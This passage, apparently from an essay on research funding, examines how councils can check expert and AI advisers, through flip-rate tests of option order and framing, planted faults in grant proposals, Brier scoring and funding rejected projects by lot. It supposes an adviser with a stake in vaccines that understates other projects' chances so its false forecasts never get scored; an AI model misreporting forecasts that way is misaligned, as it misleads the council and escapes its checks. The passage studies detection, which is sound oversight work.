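People can also misuse the right to add options. A supporter of the vaccine could add a project that has no chance of winning but draws votes away from the battery, as the dark-matter study did when nine deliberators voted. A direct vote between the vaccine and the battery would reveal the problem.

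None of this helps with an option that no deliberator has heard of. Someone at NASA's forums could suggest pushing an asteroid aside with rockets because everybody knows what rockets do, but few people could suggest a new kind of battery. The council can invite outsiders to submit options, and it can find experts without asking the adviser for names.

Kitcher's 2011 book contains a procedure that a council could adapt. *Well-Ordered Science and Public Trust in Science*, by Irzık and Kurtulmus, describes how scientists first explain to a representative group of citizens what they agree on and how they reached that view. The citizens then hear challenges to the consensus and the scientists' replies, and they keep asking questions until they have resolved their doubts. Kitcher designed this for disputes about facts. An adviser could present an option list in the same way and then answer outsiders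 who think something is missing, though somebody would still have to choose the outsiders.

A council can also make it harder to remove an option. The Spanish funder La Caixa uses language models to sort research proposals, according to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026). The lowest-scoring proposals go to two human experts for a quick review, and La Caixa rejects a proposal without a full review only if the model and both experts consider it weak. If each of the three had a 30% chance of wrongly dismissing a battery proposal, and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would do so less than 3% of the time. The risk would be higher if the experts knew the model had scored the proposal low.

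### Several rankings instead of one

An adviser who recommends a single project doesn't show how much the recommendation depends on particular assumptions. In *“Opening Up” and “Closing Down”* (2008), the policy researcher Andy Stirling argued that both expert analysis and public participation can narrow a decision to one answer too soon. He wanted advisers to open up the choice by reporting several defensible rankings of the options, each with the assumptions behind it.

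The table does this for the three-line example, with invented figures. For the third row, the chances of success within ten years are 0.20 for the vaccine, 0.35 for the battery and 0.05 for the dark-matter study.

| Assumption | Vaccine | Battery | Dark-matter study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 18 | 20 | 15 |
| The vaccine's chance is 0.40 | 24 | 20 | 15 |
| Only results within ten years count | 12 | 17.5 | 1.5 |
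| The dark-matter study's weight is doubled | 18 | 20 | 30 |

The battery still ranks first when only quick results count, so the council doesn't need to settle how patient to be. But it needs to discuss the vaccine forecast and how much it values curiosity, because either could change which option ranks first.

Stirling helped develop multicriteria mapping, a method for producing such rankings. In a study published in 2001, he and Sue Mayer asked 12 people from different sides of the British debate on genetically modified crops to compare ways of growing oilseed rape. Participants could add their own options and criteria, and gave each option an optimistic and a pessimistic score. The method required a long interview with each person, which would be hard to repeat for hundreds of research proposals.

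Someone also has to decide which assumptions are defensible. An adviser who favours the vaccine could pick four under which it always ranks first and then call the result robust. The council can make this harder by choosing some of the assumptions itself, but it would still learn nothing about a project left out of the rankings.

### The honest broker

Roger Pielke's *The Honest Broker* (2007) compares scientific advisers to people helping a visitor find somewhere to eat. An issue advocate recommends a particular restaurant, while an honest broker describes the restaurants in town and leaves the choice to the visitor. Pielke thinks advisers can support a democratic decision by widening the choice in this way.

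But a large city has thousands of restaurants. A broker who describes 20 of them leaves out the rest, and a visitor may trust the selection more because the broker isn't promoting anything.

In *Against Expertise*, Matthew Brown counts Pielke among the writers who want scientists to pass on the relevant information and leave value judgments to decision makers. Brown objects that the information already contains judgments. Before a broker can report that the vaccine has a 0.30 chance, scientists have to decide which hypothesis to test, which methods to use and how to describe the evidence. The estimate could also be wrong, and people who would suffer from an overestimate may want a different standard of evidence from those who would suffer from an underestimate.

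A council can at least ask the broker to publish the rejected options with the reason for each rejection, and read some of them. Suppose the broker has cut 300 proposals to 20, and 28 of the 280 rejected ones deserved a place. If the council draws 14 rejected proposals at random, it has about a 78% chance of finding at least one of the 28. Reading all 14 for ten minutes each takes a little over two hours. The council may not recognise a good proposal, however, and the sample can't include proposals that nobody wrote.

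### Supervision by non-experts

Many philosophers conclude from objections like Brown's that experts must make some value judgments on society's behalf. Brown uses Paul Feyerabend's *Science in a Free Society* (1978) to question whether citizens should defer to those experts. Feyerabend wanted elected committees of non-experts to examine scientific work before society relied on it, for example by reviewing the safety of nuclear power plants.

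One of his arguments applies directly to option lists. Scientists have to take some ideas for granted to make progress, but doing so can block progress in other directions. Citizens may want research in one of those directions, so they shouldn't simply accept the scientists' view that it leads nowhere. For instance, a lay committee might ask why every battery proposal uses the same metal, a question a specialist may have stopped asking years ago.

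Feyerabend thought motivated non-experts could do this work. His favourite example was the trial lawyer who learns enough to expose weaknesses in an expert's testimony. He wrote that science "is not beyond the natural shrewdness of the human race". He wanted citizens to take part even if they made worse decisions, because people learn judgment by making decisions. In research policy, patients and other people who need the results would suffer from the worse decisions made while citizens learn.

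Brown also considers two reasons why non-experts can't supervise everything. Michael Polanyi argued that scientists judge what is plausible partly through skills they can't fully put into words. Bruno Latour pointed out that someone who disputes a laboratory result may eventually need a better laboratory. A lay committee can notice when an adviser has no good answer to a question, but it can't build the battery to find out who is right.

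Feyerabend himself thought many people weren't yet ready for this role, and he wanted scientists' authority to decline gradually as citizens gained experience. In what he presents as a hasty sketch, Brown suggests that scientists, policymakers, members of the public and people with local knowledge work on policy problems together. Scientists would keep special authority within their specialties, but the group would reconsider in each case whether their results were relevant. A research council could have such a group write its list of options, instead of inviting citizens to comment on a finished one.

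### Counting how often the choice changes

Framing is easier to test for than omission. The council can change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options, and measure the flip rate, which is the share of trials in which the adviser's first choice changes.

Suppose a council gives an AI adviser 50 sets of three proposals and asks it to choose one from each. The council then reverses the order of the proposals in each set and asks again. The choice changes in 13 sets, or 26%. Some of these choices would have changed anyway, because AI systems often give different answers to the same question. So the council also repeats the original questions unchanged, and four choices change, or 8%. The new order therefore accounts for about 18 percentage points of the 26%.

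Unless a council also repeats the question unchanged, it could blame the order of the options for differences caused by chance. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that for two of three commercial models, reordering the options changed the answers about as often as simply asking again. More attempts also make a chance difference more likely. If a model randomly departs from its usual answer 5% of the time, six attempts at an unchanged question will include at least one different answer about 26% of the time.

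In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) ran a large test of this kind on 18 models that can process both text and images. They presented the options, documents or images for each question in up to six orders and counted a flip if the answer changed at all. The average flip rate was 35%, and the best model, Google's Gemini-Pro 3.1, flipped on 13.4% of questions. For two Gemini models, they also repeated some questions without changing the order. On questions about medical images, the first model's flip rate was 10% with new orders and 3% with the same order. The second model's was 14% with new orders and 10% with the same order, so chance explained much of its rate. They also checked some of the developers' published model descriptions, and none reported a flip rate of this kind.

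A council can't correct for order by discounting whatever comes first, because being first doesn't always help. Economists were more likely to read the paper at the top of their weekly email, but *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that when AI agents chose among three products, being listed first lowered a product's chance of selection by 16 to 37 percentage points, depending on the model. The smallest of these effects could be due to chance.

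### Changing the words and the grouping

Tests that change the wording need a baseline too. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models moral, medical and legal dilemmas, then retold the same facts in ways that favoured the option the model had rejected. When the retelling emphasised different values, three small open models changed their choices in 36% to 47% of cases, compared with 18% to 22% after an ordinary paraphrase. More vivid descriptions changed choices no more often than a paraphrase did. Some common remedies, including certain changes to the prompt, made the models more sensitive to framing.

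*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to research advice. Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident and a cautious version of each of 504 papers submitted to a major AI conference, with instructions to keep the scientific content the same. The cautious versions contained about 14 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, and the confident ones fewer than one. Six AI reviewers then scored the papers and consistently favoured confident writing. Changes that made the English seem more or less native had much smaller effects, which varied between models.

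A council could do the same with its own proposals before it trusts an AI's ranking of them. It would have to make sure that the two versions mean the same thing, which is difficult. The cautious papers scored lower (0.895) than the confident ones (0.965) on an automatic check of factual consistency, and removing the hedges closed only part of the gap. Some of the caution may therefore have changed what the papers claimed.

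A council's choice can also depend on whether it lists two similar vaccine projects separately or combines them into one. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested the effect of extra options on a commercial model that gives each option a probability. In one task, the model chose the topic of a bank customer's message, first from the correct topic and the strongest wrong one, then with a third topic added. Adding an unrelated or merely similar topic changed the model's first choice in 5% to 6% of cases. Adding a reworded copy of the wrong topic changed it in 15% of cases, and in 31% of cases where both original topics had been serious candidates. Some of these changes were random, since the model often gave slightly different probabilities when asked the same thing again.

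Rajput and colleagues nearly eliminated the effect by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option. But choosing the option with the strongest yes gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than asking about all the options together. A council that has its adviser score each proposal separately may face a similar trade-off, though nobody has measured it for research proposals.

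These tests are easy to run on AI advisers, which can answer the same question hundreds of times. People remember their earlier answers, so a council has to give each version to a different group.

### A steady adviser can still be wrong

Flip tests detect only choices that change with the presentation, so they miss a fixed preference. An adviser that always picks the vaccine, for example, has a flip rate of zero.

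A council can look for other weaknesses by planting faults in proposals and seeing whether the adviser notices. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) took six real applications to a British research funder and made 42 kinds of damaging change to them or to the funding calls they answered, such as inflating budgets and removing key staff. Their three AI review systems detected only 21.2% of the faults. They almost never detected a loss of clarity, and never detected that explanations of acronyms had been removed. Reviewing a proposal section by section worked better than reading it all at once or having several AI personas discuss it. All three systems used the same fairly small model, so a newer one might do much better.

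The council should run such tests with the same system and instructions it uses in practice. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement between AI and expert rankings varied substantially with the model, the funding call and the prompt, so a good result on last year's call may be weak evidence of how the system will do on this year's.

### Scoring forecasts

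A council can check an adviser's forecasts against what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, the same squared error as in the earlier battery example, averaged over all the projects:

BS = (1/*N*) Σ (*f*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²,

where *N* is the number of projects, *f*ᵢ is the forecast chance that project *i* will succeed, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. If forecasts don't affect the results or which projects get scored, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really think.

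Research funding doesn't meet the second condition, because a project that nobody funds has no result to score. Suppose an adviser with a stake in vaccines correctly gives 20 vaccine projects a 0.40 chance of success each, but gives 200 projects in other fields a 0.05 chance when their true chance is 0.30. The council funds only the vaccine projects, and eight succeed. The adviser's Brier score is 0.24, the best expected score for projects with a 0.40 chance, because the 200 false forecasts are never scored.

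### Funding some projects at random

The council can expose this adviser by funding 20 of the 200 projects, chosen at random. The adviser's forecasts imply that about one will succeed, but on average six will. If the forecasts were right, six or more successes would happen only about once in 3,000 draws.

Counting successes reveals more than the Brier score does. On these 20 projects the adviser would score about 0.27, only a little worse than the 0.24 for the vaccine projects, because results that are hard to predict produce poor scores even for honest forecasters. An adviser who gave the correct forecast of 0.30 would have scored 0.21. A council that doesn't know the true chance can't make that comparison, but it can see that six projects succeeded when the adviser's forecasts implied one.

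Drawing the rejected projects by lot matters because any other method could bias the sample. If the adviser chose which ones to test, it could pick the weakest, and a council that chose its favourites might get unusually good ones.

Twenty projects are enough to expose a large bias but not a small one. If the council treats four or more successes as a warning, it will catch this adviser about 89% of the time and wrongly suspect an honest one less than 2% of the time. With five projects, a similar rule would miss the bias more than half the time. The council would need about 110 projects to distinguish a forecast of 0.20 from a true chance of 0.30, and more than 800 to detect that the vaccine forecast of 0.34 should have been 0.30.

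The check loses the most value when the adviser is right. If every project would be worth 50 points if it succeeded, a recommended project with a 0.40 chance of success is worth 20 points on average. Replacing it with a project whose true chance is 0.30 loses 5 points on average, but if the adviser's estimate of 0.05 was correct, the loss is 17.5 points. A council with a large budget could reserve a few per cent of it for such checks, but one that can fund only a single project can't use the method.

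Several funders already draw lots, though for other reasons. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began doing so in the 2010s for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. From 2017, Germany's Volkswagen Foundation had a jury choose some of the projects in its Experiment! programme and drew others by lot from those that met its standards. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses lots when its reviewers can't choose between proposals of similar quality. In a survey that Mengyao Liu and colleagues published in 2020, 63% of the Explorer Grant applicants who responded found lots acceptable for those grants, but only 40% found them acceptable for other kinds of grant.

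These programmes show that funders can run a lottery and that many scientists will accept one. They don't test advisers in the way described here, because experts remove the proposals they consider unsuitable before the draw. To test those rejections, a funder would have to enter some of the rejected proposals in the draw, except any that were unsafe or unethical. It would also have to accept proposals from outside the adviser's list, or the lottery could never fund a battery that the adviser had left off.

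The results may come too late to help. A battery project might take ten years, and by then the council will have made many other decisions and the AI model that gave the forecast will probably no longer be in use. Early milestones arrive sooner, but they test a different forecast. The method works best where experiments are quick, as they often are in machine learning.

Random funding can also help with a problem Khosrowi raises about research recommenders. Once scientists follow a system's recommendations, it is hard to find out what they would have discovered without it. Projects drawn by lot give at least some evidence about the research that the system would have led scientists to ignore.

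### What developers trained the system to predict

A research recommender may accurately predict something other than what the council wants to know. Khosrowi recommends that developers disclose what a recommender predicts, such as citations, experts' ratings or whether two ideas will appear together in a paper. He also wants them to study what else correlates with that target and, where possible, separate the two. If battery papers get few citations because few people work on batteries, a system trained on citations will rank battery research low whatever its merits. A developer could reduce this bias by comparing papers only with others from fields of a similar size.

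From disclosure, a council can learn which values to look for, but not how much they affected the list. To measure that effect, Khosrowi proposes sensitivity studies, in which researchers change the target and see how the recommendations change. Suppose a system trained on citations recommends ten projects, and only three of them remain when developers retrain it on experts' ratings. The council then knows that the list depends heavily on the choice of target, and it can ask which target is closer to what it wants.

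He also proposes simulating a network of scientists who respond to the system's predictions. In an invented example, 100 laboratories are spread evenly over 20 topics, and the system predicts that most will soon work on five of them. Each year, a fifth of the laboratories working on other topics switch to one of the five.

| Year | Laboratories on the five topics | Laboratories on the other 15 |
|---|---|---|
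| Start | 25 | 75 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 52 | 48 |
| 3 | 62 | 38 |

By the second year the prediction has come true, although the system knew nothing about which topics were better.

Simulations take few resources and can explore effects that would take years to appear, but their results depend on whether the simulated laboratories follow the predictions or avoid them. Khosrowi therefore also calls for experiments on how real researchers use these systems and how this affects the speed, diversity and originality of their work.

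Disclosure may be less informative for a general-purpose language model. Its developers trained it to predict text and then to give answers that people or other AI systems rated highly, so no single training target explains why it prefers the vaccine. A council also can't retrain the model to find out how the training contributed to that preference.

### Which checks need another expert

Deliberators can themselves reverse the order of a list and ask again, read a random sample of rejected proposals, draw projects by lot, and check forecasts against results, such as six successes where one was forecast. They can also demand a new list even if they can't write one.

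Deliberators need help with other checks. They may not see that "full protection against one of two equally common strains" and "half the overall risk" describe the same benefit. They need somebody who knows batteries to judge whether a battery project has succeeded, and a developer to retrain a recommender. They then depend on whoever does the checking instead of on the first adviser.

Irzık and Kurtulmus suggest that people who can't follow an expert's work can still judge the expert by qualifications, standing among peers, conflicts of interest, past misconduct, and willingness to share data and answer critics. They also argue that trust can pass from one person to another. If readers have strong reasons to believe that a journalist took care in deciding to trust a scientist, they can trust the scientist too. A council could rely on an auditor in the same way, but if the auditor trusted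 the wrong person, so would the council.

These signs are easier to check than the science, but like Kitcher's weighting by past performance, they favour fields that have had money.

An auditor's job is often narrower than an adviser's, so it is easier to find an auditor with no stake in the answer. A statistician who knows nothing about vaccines can check whether two descriptions give the same reduction in risk, and another can verify the calculation in minutes. But the council has to ask someone who knows the field whether a missing line of research deserved a place on the list, and that person will often want the funding for it.
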